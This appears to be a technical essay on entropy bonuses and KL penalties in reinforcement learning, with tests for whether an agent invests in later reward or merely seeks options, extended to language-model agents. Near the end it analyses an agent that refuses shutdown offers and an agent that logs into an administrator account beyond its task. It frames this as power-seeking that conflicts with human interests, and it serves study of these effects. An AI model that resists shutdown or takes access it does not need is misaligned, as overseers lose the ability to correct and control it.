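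Zhan and colleagues built the separate critics to improve performance. They also replaced the usual target for average entropy with a budget for total discounted entropy. On a simulated humanoid robot, their full algorithm scored 12,542 over five runs. It scored 11,786 with separate critics but the usual target, and 11,455 with neither change. Separating the critics therefore added 331 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs in either of those last two groups. This is little evidence that separate critics improve performance by themselves, though a tester can use them even if they don't.

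### States where every action is equally bad

Zhang and colleagues used a similar pair of critics, one for soft value and one for plain value, to find out why soft actor-critic fails at some control tasks. In their small example, where the agent picks a number twice, a first choice that leads to the good state has a soft value of −0.603, lower than the −0.304 for one that leads to the bad state. The plain critic ranked the two choices correctly.

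The gap was wider in practice. To avoid the penalty of 20 in the good state, the agent learned a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.027, much narrower than the safe range required. Zhang and colleagues calculated soft values of about −1.70 and −0.49 from the learned policies. Restricting the shape of the policy can thus make precise control look even less attractive than the exact formula does.

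A sweep of α would have exposed the problem easily. Ignoring the negligible contribution of the unsafe actions, the good state has the higher soft value whenever

1 + α log 0.2 > −1 + α log 2,

which holds for α below about 0.87. This doesn't mean that every such trap requires a large α. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by α reproduces the same preference at any α. They also show that, for any α, they can choose a reward for the bad state that is worse than the best reward in the good state but still attracts the soft-optimal agent. At α = 0.1, that reward would have to lie between about 0.77 and 1, so the agent could lose at most about 0.23 units by going there.

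Their theorem that added states can make the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst one rests on a construction they call an entropy bifurcation extension. They take any problem with continuous actions, pick a state, and insert a new state before each state that can follow it. In the inserted state, one range of actions leads on to the original next state and another range leads to a dead end. If w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two ranges, and Q₁ and Q₂ the values of the actions in them, the soft value of the inserted state is

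V = α log [w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)].

Adjusting the widths and the reward at the dead end can give the inserted state any soft value. The agent's policy at the chosen state depends only on the soft values of the inserted states, so these adjustments can make it follow any probability distribution without changing the chosen state's soft value or the policy anywhere else. An agent that maximizes only task reward is unaffected, because it always takes an action that leads onward, and a small added reward cancels the extra step of discounting. Applying the construction to every state gives the full result.

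The theorem concerns the policy at the end of training, so better exploration wouldn't help. But it shows only that such problems exist, and they become extreme when α is small. Raising the soft value of an inserted state by 1 unit through width alone requires a range about 2.7 times as wide at α = 1, and about 22,000 times as wide at α = 0.1. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary tasks contain similar traps.

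Zhang and colleagues looked for them in the three tasks where soft actor-critic did worse than PPO, all of which need precise control. In the first, a wheeled vehicle follows a curved track at high speed and has to steer correctly from the start. In the second, a quadrotor follows a straight path after a small disturbance, and the agent sets the speed of each of its four rotors. The third, Opencat, simulates a four-legged robot with eight joints. Soft actor-critic learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor, where the agent controlled only total thrust and one turning force, but it always failed on the realistic version.

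The critics' value estimates explain this result. The soft critic gave higher values to thrust too low to hold the quadrotor up, just as it had to steering the vehicle further off its path. The plain critic gave higher values to different rotor speeds, close to those PPO had learned.

The agent was drawn to states where every action was equally bad. The vehicle has the same two controls, steering and throttle, on and off the track. But once it is too far off to recover, its actions don't make much difference, so it can act at random without losing more reward. On the track, random steering loses reward, so the policy has to stay precise and earns little entropy bonus. The bonus therefore rewards a hopeless situation as if it offered many options. The same mechanism that makes the agent in the two-door example look patient would probably make this vehicle look reckless to an observer.

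Entropy helped in three other tasks. Soft actor-critic went around the wall in Obstacle2D and learned to steady a two-link arm near its upright position, while PPO repeatedly let the arm fall. Soft actor-critic also did better on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At one point in training, the soft critic gave a high value to leaning far forward, a risky move that the plain critic rated below more stable poses. The move turned out to be a step toward faster hopping. A low plain value during training is therefore weak evidence that a choice has no future benefit, because the agent may not yet have learned how to use the position it reaches.

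To test whether the soft values caused the failures, Zhang and colleagues built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. At each state, it samples several actions and compares the soft critic's list of values for them with the plain critic's list. If the lists are similar, it updates the policy with the soft critic as usual. If they differ too much, it uses the plain critic. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, and standard deviations.

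| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

SAC-AdaEnt improved performance on both tasks where entropy had hurt it and lost little on Hopper. The quadrotor result is stronger because the vehicle scores varied widely between runs. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor. Tuning applies a single α to all states, which could explain the quadrotor result if the agent needs precision only in certain critical states. The same switch also improved soft Q-learning on all three tasks, so the problem isn't specific to soft actor-critic.

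Zhang and colleagues don't recommend SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, since comparing the critics across the whole range of actions becomes unrealistic when there are many controls. It also compares them by cosine similarity, which can hide a conflict when the same amount is added to every value. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, and it is 1 when they are proportional. At the doors, the soft values are 1 and 1.248 and the plain values are 1 and 0, so the similarity is 0.62 and the switch would probably detect the conflict. If the agent also received 1 unit at every step whatever it did, all four values would rise by 10 and the similarity would be 0.998, though the agent's choices would stay the same. A tester should compare differences between actions instead of the raw values.

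### What a plain critic leaves out

The plain critic estimates the task reward of the agent's policy, including its random actions, so it can undervalue a good investment. Suppose one of the four actions in the room gives 0.12 units of reward each time and the other three give nothing. An agent that always took the rewarded action would collect 1.08 units through door B, slightly more than the 1 unit at door A. At α = 0.1, the soft-optimal agent takes that action 53% of the time in the room, so the plain critic values door B at only 0.57 units.

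A tester who reads this figure will correctly conclude that this agent gives up 1 unit and recovers little more than half of it. But if the tester anneals α to zero, the agent will still prefer door B, because a more precise agent recovers more than 1 unit there. The plain critic shows whether the agent's own behavior recovers what it gives up, and the ablation shows whether the best behavior would. To estimate the value of the best behavior from the same experience, the tester can train another critic that assumes the best action at every later step, as Q-learning does. This critic should arrive at 1.08 for door B, provided the agent has tried the rewarded action often enough.

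A single number for expected reward also conceals when the reward should arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace it with a list: the expected reward at each of the next N steps, and a final entry for everything later. The entries add up to the usual value. In their example, a drone with γ = 0.95 can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The values are close, at 3.26 and 3.52, but the lists look quite different:

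up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81.

The network learns such a list by comparing its predictions at successive steps. Its prediction for the reward three steps away should equal γ times the next state's prediction for the reward two steps away. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone didn't produce correct entries, so they applied this rule to each entry separately. They retrained existing agents on three Atari games, and the new agents scored close to the originals, though training was about 10% slower.

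The 40-entry lists showed that the agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders and about every 15 steps in Breakout. Subtracting one action's list from another's shows how the choice between them changes the expected rewards. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing brought a reward a little sooner than doing nothing, and after that the two lists were the same, so the choice affected only when the agent collected the reward.

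At the doors, subtracting the list for door A from the list for door B gives

room: −1, 0, 0, 0, …

corridor: −1, 0.125, 0.112, 0.101, …

The agent gives up 1 unit in both cases, but it expects to get the unit back only with the corridor, and the tester can see at which steps. The tester can also use the list to recognize a mistaken investment. If the list contains later rewards that never arrive, the agent was pursuing task reward and misjudged it. The tester could not learn this from the room or from a count of the rewards received.

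The tester has to apply the method to the plain critic. Towers and colleagues used agents with no entropy bonus, and a list made from soft values would show the same stream of future gains for the room as for the corridor. The list also has to be long enough. At γ = 0.9, 40 entries cover 98.5% of the value of a steady stream of reward, but at γ = 0.99 they cover only a third, and the rest falls into the final entry, which doesn't show when the reward arrives. Grouping ten steps into each entry extends the list to 400 steps and covers about 98%, but makes the timing less exact.

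## Test designs that tell entropy-seeking from investment

Testers can look for entropy credit directly if they can read the training code or train a second critic. They cannot prove its presence from the agent's choices alone, because any soft-optimal policy is also optimal for some agent that maximizes only reward.

### Why one environment cannot settle the question

Take a soft-optimal policy π, and give a second agent no entropy bonus but a different reward,

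r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − α log π(a | s).

Rearranging the softmax formula gives Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) = V(s). Every action in state s is therefore worth V(s) to the second agent if it follows π from the next step on. Since no action is better than another, π is optimal for that agent.

The new reward is 1.256 units for taking door A, 0.008 for taking door B and 0.139 for each action in the room. The actions in the room add 1.248 units to door B's value, so both doors are worth 1.256 units. An agent that maximizes only this reward can therefore take door B 92% of the time without losing any reward.

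Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive the same equality for agents penalized for departing from a reference policy in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, and call it an indifference condition. The second agent is indifferent between all policies, which is a weakness in the argument because its reward doesn't explain why it takes door B 92% of the time rather than 10%.

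A more natural rival has a definite preference. Suppose an agent trained with entropy cost alone receives 0.125 units of task reward for going through door B and another 0.125 for every step in the room. Door B is then worth 1.248 units to it. It takes door B 92% of the time and chooses evenly among the four actions in the room, exactly as the soft-optimal agent does. Watching the two agents would never reveal a difference, inside the room or outside it.

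### What behavior reveals about reward, horizon and temperature

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved how much a single policy leaves open, even for an observer who knows α, γ and the rules of the environment. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

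r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π soft-optimal, with v as its soft value. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy reveals only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

If we set v to 13.86 in the room and leave it unchanged elsewhere, door B has a reward of −11.2 units and the room gives a reward of 1.248 units per step. If we set v to zero everywhere, the agent prefers door B only for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard methods in effect make v constant, which amounts to assuming that the observed agent is myopic.

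The possible rewards do give the same total. In the version where the room gives 1.248 units per step, the agent loses 11.2 units at the door and gets 11.2 back, so door B is worth zero and door A is still better by 1 unit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that all rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy rank policies in the same order. The observer can therefore learn that door B is 1 unit worse overall, but not whether any reward arrives later.

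This conclusion depends more on the γ the observer assumes than on the α. An observer who assumes α = 0.2 instead of 0.1 infers rewards that are twice as large but still ranks door A first. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 credits the room with less entropy, which reverses the ranking and makes door B appear better by 0.109 units.

A wrong guess about the role of entropy can also reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate compare soft-optimal agents with Boltzmann-rational ones, which apply a softmax to the action values under optimal behavior and give no credit for future entropy. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the best action most often, but a soft-optimal agent may take a worse one more often. An observer who mistakes the soft-optimal agent at the doors for a Boltzmann-rational one concludes that door B is better by 0.248 units.

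Observing more agents helps to determine when the reward arrives. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition for this that an observer can check from the environment's rules. They also showed that no number of agents is enough if the environment contains something the agents can't influence, such as the weather. This doesn't matter here, because a reward that depends only on the weather is the same whatever the agent does.

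The door example shows a limit of the method. The log odds in favor of door B are 2.48 at γ = 0.9 and −4.45 at γ = 0.8. The steps after the door have a total weight of γ/(1−γ), or 9 and 4 respectively, so the room adds 6.93/5 = 1.386, or log 4, to the log odds per unit of weight. An observer who assumes the agent gets credit for future entropy attributes all of this to the room's four actions and concludes that the room gives no reward. An observer who assumes no such credit concludes that the room gives a reward of α log 4, or 0.139 units, per step. The theorems assume that future entropy counts, which is what the tester wants to find out.

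They also take the discount factors as known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer those too. In a toy problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid could reproduce the behavior when matched with a suitable reward, and about 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks.

Temperature is another unknown, since the policy depends only on the ratio of rewards to temperature. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, proved that an observer can recover both if the environment and γ are known, every state can be reached from every other, and the rewards are set by convention to average zero over the actions in each state and to have a fixed overall size. The method helps distinguish a difference in goals from a difference in randomness, and Zhu and colleagues applied it to the migration of white storks.

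But the first convention makes an agent that invests in later reward look like one that simply likes door B. Suppose the corridor behind door B gives a reward of 0.139 units per step. The corridor has only one action, and the convention requires rewards to average zero across actions, so the recorded reward there is zero. The method then records a reward of 0.124 units for door B itself and −0.124 for door A.

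### Why a shorter horizon does not help

Discounting applies to the entropy bonus exactly as it applies to reward, so retraining the agent with a shorter horizon doesn't distinguish investment from entropy-seeking. The shorter horizon lowers the value of both the room and the corridor. At γ = 0.8, a soft-optimal agent rarely takes door B in either case.

Testing at a shorter horizon can still show when the benefit arrives. Suppose door B leads to a single payment of 1.386 units one step later. The agent takes door B 92% of the time at γ = 0.9, as before, but still takes it 75% of the time at γ = 0.8. By measuring the choice at several horizons, a tester can rule out an early lump sum, but not a steady stream of reward.

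Observers sometimes reason in the other direction and infer an agent's horizon from the reward it gives up. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, gives a method for finding every γ at which an agent's behavior is optimal, when the rewards are known. In its simplest example, an agent that turns down 1 unit now for 1 unit at every later step must have a γ of at least ½. In general, the answer is a range of values or several separate ranges. The method assumes that the agent maximizes reward alone. If an agent chose the room that pays nothing, the method would find no suitable γ, and the tester could conclude that something other than task reward was involved.

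### Copying the actions

Since the room adds exactly log 4 per unit of weight, the tester can change the number of actions and see whether this figure follows. Suppose the tester replaces every action in the room with two copies and retrains the agent. If the agent gets credit for future entropy, the odds in favor of door B are multiplied by

2^(γ/(1−γ)) = 2⁹ = 512.

This holds for any α and any payoffs in the room, so the tester doesn't need to know either. Increasing the number of actions from two to four, for instance, raises the soft-optimal agent's chance of taking door B from 2% to 92%. An agent that invests in task reward does not change its choice, and neither does one trained with entropy cost alone.

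The tester should copy every action in the room. If only one action earns reward and the tester copies only the useless ones, an agent trained with entropy cost alone will take useless actions more often, which lowers the value of the room. The copies also have to be inside the room, because a copy of door B would make any agent that chooses at random pick B more often.

Duplicate actions do not attract an agent that seeks empowerment. Suppose such an agent adds 0.1 times the one-step empowerment of each later state to its task reward and always takes the best action. It ignores a room with four interchangeable actions, where empowerment is zero. If the tester makes each action lead to a different part of the room, empowerment there rises to log 4, door B becomes worth 1.248 units, and the agent always takes that door. The soft-optimal agent takes door B 92% of the time with either version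 of the room.

Information gathering needs a separate test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent starts by pressing one of three buttons. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display. The other two keep the display on, and the agent can then change the digit it shows. An agent that maximizes empowerment never presses the revealing button, because it would lose control of the display, while an agent that seeks information about the alarm always does. All three buttons keep working whichever one the agent presses, so a soft-optimal agent with no task reward presses each one first a third of the time.

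### Equal numbers of actions and different payoffs

Now suppose that both doors lead to rooms with four interchangeable actions, and the room behind door B pays w units per step. The entropy is the same behind both doors and cancels. The log odds in favor of door B are

(9w − 1)/α,

so the agent should switch doors at w = 0.111. At w = 0.139, the soft-optimal agent takes door B 92% of the time, and at w = 0 about once in 22,000 trials. The agent with entropy cost alone does the same, and the two agents without random choices switch completely.

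This test serves as a control. It does not separate the explanations, because all four agents pursue later reward when it is available. If an agent still prefers door B at w = 0, the size of the action set is not the reason, and the tester should look for a habit or a bias toward one label. If the agent ignores w, it has not learned to invest in this environment. The tester can also estimate α from the slope, because a less random agent switches more sharply.

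### Removing the payoff and retraining

In many environments, the state that offers more choice also gives more reward. Suppose door A again leads to a single action, while door B leads to a room with four interchangeable actions, each with a reward of 0.139 units. The tester then removes that reward and trains a new agent from scratch. An investor goes from always taking door B to never taking it. The agent with entropy cost alone goes from taking door B in 92% of trials to 0.005%. The soft-optimal agent goes from taking door B in all but about one in 3 million trials to taking it in about 12 of 13.

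The change in the soft-optimal agent's choices looks small, but the payoff supplied half of the room's value. The tester can measure this by varying the reward at door A to find the amount that makes the agent indifferent. Removing the payoff lowers this amount from 2.495 to 1.248 units for the soft-optimal agent, and from 1.248 to zero for an investor. Task reward does not explain the amount that remains.

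The tester learns much less by removing the payoff without retraining. The agents still act on what they learned before the payoff was removed, so all four keep taking door B. Someone who expected an investor to stop would wrongly conclude that none of them had been investing. A switch is more informative, because the agent must have noticed the change and taken it into account. It can do that only if it can observe the payoff before choosing, for example because its instructions state it.

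Training the same agent further can leave its old habit in place, so training a new agent gives a cleaner result, provided it explores both doors.

### Multiplying the rewards and measuring the loss

A tester who can't change α can multiply all the rewards by ten instead, which has the same effect as dividing α by ten. This separates two cases that looked identical before the change. Door A now gives 10 units. If door B leads to the room, where the entropy is still worth 1.248, a retrained soft-optimal agent practically never takes door B. If door B leads to the corridor, which now gives 1.386 units per step, the agent takes door B practically every time.

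The test also detects other bonuses of fixed size. If the four actions have different effects, the empowerment seeker switches from door B to door A, while an investor makes the same choices as before. The tester has to multiply every reward, because raising the reward at door A alone would eventually make an investor switch too. The test also fails if the program rescales rewards or adjusts α automatically.

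A tester can instead vary only the reward at door A to measure how much the agent loses. With the unrewarded room behind door B, the soft-optimal agent's average loss peaks at 0.93 units, when door A gives about 1.03 units. With entropy cost alone, the loss never exceeds 0.03 units. If an agent still takes door B nearly every time when door A gives 3 units, it loses more than the maximum of 1.386 units that entropy credit allows, and the tester needs another explanation.

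One possibility is an agent whose preferences change over time. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then receive a benefit of 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. An observer sees it give up reward for an option it never uses, as the soft-optimal agent does for the room, but this agent gets no entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate proved that for agents like this, behavior alone generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

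### Offering an early or a late choice

Soft-optimal agents tend to prefer an early choice, while an agent that expects to learn something should prefer a late one. To test this, the experimenter removes the reward at door A and promises a delivery in 20 steps whichever door the agent takes. Door B lets the agent choose one of four crates at the next step, and door A lets it choose when the delivery arrives. The agent has only one action available while it waits.

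If the crates are identical, an investor has no reason to prefer either door. An agent trained with only an entropy cost takes each door half the time. The soft-optimal agent takes door B 75% of the time, because door B lets it collect the entropy bonus for its choice 19 steps sooner.

Now suppose only one crate contains a reward, worth 1 unit, and the agent learns which one just before delivery. Choosing late yields 0.122 units of discounted task reward and choosing early yields a quarter of that, so an investor always waits. The soft-optimal agent chooses early 58% of the time and loses about 44% of the available reward. With entropy cost alone, the agent chooses early 29% of the time, because the difference in reward is small compared with α. The empowerment seeker always chooses early, because its bonus for controlling which crate it gets also arrives sooner.

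The gym example shows why the tester needs both versions. An agent that foresees it will change its mind has a good reason to commit to exercising when it buys the membership, but that reason for choosing early disappears when the crates are identical.

### Predictions and a suggested order

The table gives the chance of taking door B before and after each change, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the room has four interchangeable actions and gives no reward. All agents are retrained after each change.

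| Test | Reward investor | Soft-optimal agent | Entropy cost only | Empowerment seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the room's two actions to make four | 0% → 0% | 2% → 92% | 0.005% → 0.005% | 0% → 0% |
| Give the four actions different effects | 0% → 0% | 92% → 92% | 0.005% → 0.005% | 0% → 100% |
| Put four actions behind each door, raise the payoff behind B from 0 to 0.139 | 0% → 100% | 0.005% → 92% | 0.005% → 92% | 0% → 100% |
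| Remove a payoff of 0.139 from the room | 100% → 0% | over 99.99% → 92% | 92% → 0.005% | 100% → 0% |
| Multiply all rewards by ten | 0% → 0% | 92% → practically never | 0.005% → practically never | 0% → 0% |
| Vary the reward at door A (largest average loss) | 0 | 0.93 units | 0.03 units | 0 |
| Offer an early choice when information comes late (chance of choosing early) | 0% | 58% | 29% | 100% |

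The control with equal numbers of actions should come first. It shows whether the agent can invest at all, reveals habits and label biases, and gives an estimate of α for the later predictions. Copying the actions should come next, because it has the largest effect and depends on the fewest assumptions. If the copies make no difference, the tester can drop the explanation that the agent is credited for future entropy, and then test for empowerment by giving the actions different effects.

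Removing the payoff then shows how much of the preference comes from task reward. Multiplying the rewards is a good check on the result, since it should expose any fixed bonus the tester hasn't thought of. Measuring the loss comes next and tests whether entropy can account for the whole sacrifice. The timing test belongs at the end because its effect is small enough that telling 58% from 29% takes about two dozen trials, and because several kinds of agent choose early for different reasons. Each test also needs several training runs, because repeated trials of one agent can't show how much the result varies between runs.

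No published study seems to put the same agent through all of these tests, although the literature is scattered enough that one could exist. Researchers have used parts of the tests for other purposes. Baram and colleagues copied actions to study exploration, Yu and colleagues separated entropy cost from entropy reward to improve performance, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed task reward to model animal behavior. The percentages in the table were calculated for an exactly solved problem, and a trained network may produce different ones.

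### What a positive result allows a tester to conclude

If the agent follows the soft-optimal column throughout, its sacrifice is no longer evidence that it aims at later task reward, because an agent without that aim would behave the same way. This removes one reason to think the agent's goals extend far into the future, but it is not evidence that they don't. The agent may also invest when there is something to invest in, and the control test would show whether it does.

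The agent still keeps its options open after deployment. If shutdown leaves it with a single action, as door A does, it will refuse 92% of the time when an operator offers it 1 unit to accept shutdown. In a similar argument about empowerment, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) claims that power-seeking, usually explained as a means to later reward, can also come from an intrinsic drive to keep many actions available, and that it may conflict with human interests in either case.

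Given this finding, the operator should not expect to discourage the agent by removing the rewards that power might bring. That would work on an investor, but this agent's preference grows when less task reward is at stake. The operator can, however, calculate how much reward would overcome its resistance, and doubling the offer to 2 units would almost end the refusals.

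## Language models trained with entropy bonuses or KL penalties

A soft-optimal agent is drawn to the room behind door B because that room has more actions than the state behind door A. A language model, by contrast, picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, the same actions are available in every state until the model produces the token that ends its response.

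The number of sensible next tokens varies. Partway through a name there may be only one, while a new sentence can begin in many ways. *R^3* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, cites an analysis in which a small set of high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately influenced the variety of a model's reasoning.

An agent that browses the web or calls tools also acts in turns, each a single message or command followed by a reply from the environment. A turn's entropy is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, so different wordings of the same command count separately, like the interchangeable actions in the room. The number of useful commands also differs between states, since an agent logged in to an administrator's account can do more than an agent on the login page. If training counted future entropy as reward, the agent would have a reason to log in even when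 its task didn't require it.

### A reference model in place of a count

Developers more often penalize a language model for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain that the penalty should keep the model's language from drifting, stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, and preserve what it already knows. The objective is

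E[R] − β KL(π ‖ ref),

where R is the task reward for a whole response, ref is the reference model and β is the penalty weight. The divergence for a response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens.

The uniform default policy discussed earlier is a special case, and the derivation is nearly the same. The value of a state is

V = Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ref(a)).

Substituting the best policy, which chooses each action in proportion to ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β), gives

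V(s) = β log Σ ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The sum is the average of exp(Q/β) under the reference model. So, as with the uniform default policy, the agent gets no credit for having many actions available, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The penalty does favor contexts in which the reference model already tends to continue well. When reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, applying the formula token by token gives

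V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)],

where the average covers every way the reference model might finish from s. If it earns the highest reward R* with probability p, and everything else earns much less, the value is about R* − β log(1/p).

Suppose an agent picks one of two tools in its first turn and answers a question in its second. A correct answer earns 1 unit and a wrong one earns nothing. The reference model picks each tool half the time, and it answers correctly 20% of the time with tool A and 80% of the time with tool B. At β = 0.1,

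tool A: V = 0.1 × log(0.8 + 0.2e¹⁰) = 0.839

tool B: V = 0.1 × log(0.2 + 0.8e¹⁰) = 0.978.

The trained agent answers correctly almost every time with either tool, but it picks tool B 80% of the time. If a correct answer with tool A earns 1.1 units, the agent still picks tool B 60% of the time, giving up a tenth of a unit each time with no later gain. It is partly right to say that the agent prefers the tool that leaves it more ways to succeed, but each way counts only in proportion to how often the reference model would take it.

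The sacrifice has a ceiling here too. Since the trained policy π has the highest penalized value, and a divergence is never negative,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ β KL(π* ‖ ref).

The best policy always picks tool A and answers correctly, which the reference model does one time in ten. At β = 0.1, the agent can therefore lose at most 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 units, and it actually loses about 0.06. At β = 0.001, the most it can lose is 0.0023 units. But if both tools give the same reward, the agent still picks tool B about four times as often as tool A at β = 0.001, because β cancels out.

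### A penalty in the return or in the loss

Shah and colleagues describe two places where developers put the KL penalty. Training on human feedback with PPO usually adds it to the reward. GRPO, a popular method for reasoning models that scores each response against others to the same prompt, adds it to the loss, which the training program minimizes directly. These two placements parallel the distinction between entropy reward and entropy cost.

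Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what the loss leaves out. Let ρₜ be the trained model's probability for token t divided by the reference model's. To reduce the divergence of the whole response, the program should adjust token t according to

∇log π(yₜ) × (log ρₜ + log ρₜ₊₁ + log ρₜ₊₂ + …).

Even a correct token-level loss keeps only the first term in the bracket, so a token gets no credit for leading to text where later penalties are small.

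Common code also gets the first term wrong. A program has to estimate the divergence from the tokens it samples, and two popular estimators are

K1 = log ρ

K3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ.

K1 and K3 both estimate the KL correctly on average, but their gradients are not correct on average. Differentiating K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the model receives no penalty. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of KL(ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that a third estimator, K2 = ½(log ρ)², has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. A tester therefore can't tell from the term "KL penalty" in a published recipe whether training penalized the model.

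The table applies these differences to the two tools at β = 0.1, treating each turn as one action.

| Where the penalty enters | Chance of tool B, equal rewards | Chance of tool B, tool A pays 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 80% | 60% |
| Loss, correct gradient for each turn | 50% | 27% |
| Loss, K3 | 64% | 40% |

With the correct gradient in the loss, the agent has no preference between equally rewarded tools. The K3 agent favors tool B because the swapped divergence makes it answer wrongly about 8% of the time with tool A and 2% with tool B, so it earns more reward with tool B. Like the agent that avoids the ledge, its choice accounts for its own mistakes.

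The placement of the KL penalty also affects response length. If the penalty is in the return, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Responses with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model, so the penalty creates no general incentive to continue or to stop. The agent ends early only if continuing would require further departures from the reference model. If the penalty is in the loss, training pulls the probability of stopping at each step toward the reference model's, but it gives the agent no credit for avoiding later penalties.

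An entropy bonus in the return would have a much stronger effect. A token chosen uniformly at random from 100,000 options has an entropy of 11.5 nats. With an entropy coefficient of 0.001, 87 such tokens would earn about as much as a correct answer with a reward of 1. If the grader checked only the final answer, the agent would do best to write random tokens until it had just enough room left to answer. If the bonus were only in the loss, the agent would write somewhat more randomly but would gain nothing by making its response longer.

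These predictions follow from the formulas. Experiments with language models have tested the narrower question of how the penalty affects learning. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and putting K3 in the reward made it collapse. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting future penalties, because the two setups also penalize different divergences.

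Tang and Munos come closer to isolating it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them. A loss that counted each token's effect on later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss. When they instead trained the small model on mathematics with β = 0.001, it stayed close to its reference, and two of the penalties performed about the same. Neither group measured whether a model preferred contexts that were easy for its reference.

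Some recipes drop the penalty, which removes this preference. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β generally gave higher scores in their main experiments. But training without a penalty became unstable when the training responses came from outdated copies of the model, as often happens in large training runs. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

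Researchers who train reasoning models usually worry about too little entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse, in which a model's probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens during training. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether an answer is right. The paper attributes the collapse mainly to updates on tokens from better-than-average responses, and reduces it by reweighting those updates. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a narrower group, the tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability. Leaving these tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested.

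Simpler remedies have worked less well. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an entropy term with a fixed coefficient to the loss does not prevent entropy collapse. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), raising the sampling temperature only delays collapse, and methods that concentrate learning on high-entropy tokens often fail to control entropy reliably. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that treating every token alike is part of the problem, and combines token-level control with a better ordering of the training questions.

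Entropy collapse is evidence against strong entropy-seeking, because an agent that earned a large credit for future entropy would not give it up by becoming predictable. Most of these remedies also change the policy update and not the return, so they keep a model's choices varied without rewarding it for reaching states where its choices can vary more. *R^3* is an exception because it ranks partly correct or unfinished responses by the pattern of entropy within them and uses the ranking as a reward for the whole response. Early tokens can then earn credit for the entropy of later ones, so testers should consider entropy a possible cause when a model trained this way sacrifices reward.

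### Empowerment and the login page

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much information an agent's action carries about the state a random number of steps later. They call the average of this measure over the states the agent visits effective empowerment. Effective empowerment depends on how the agent behaves, while the usual definition of empowerment assumes the most informative choice of actions.

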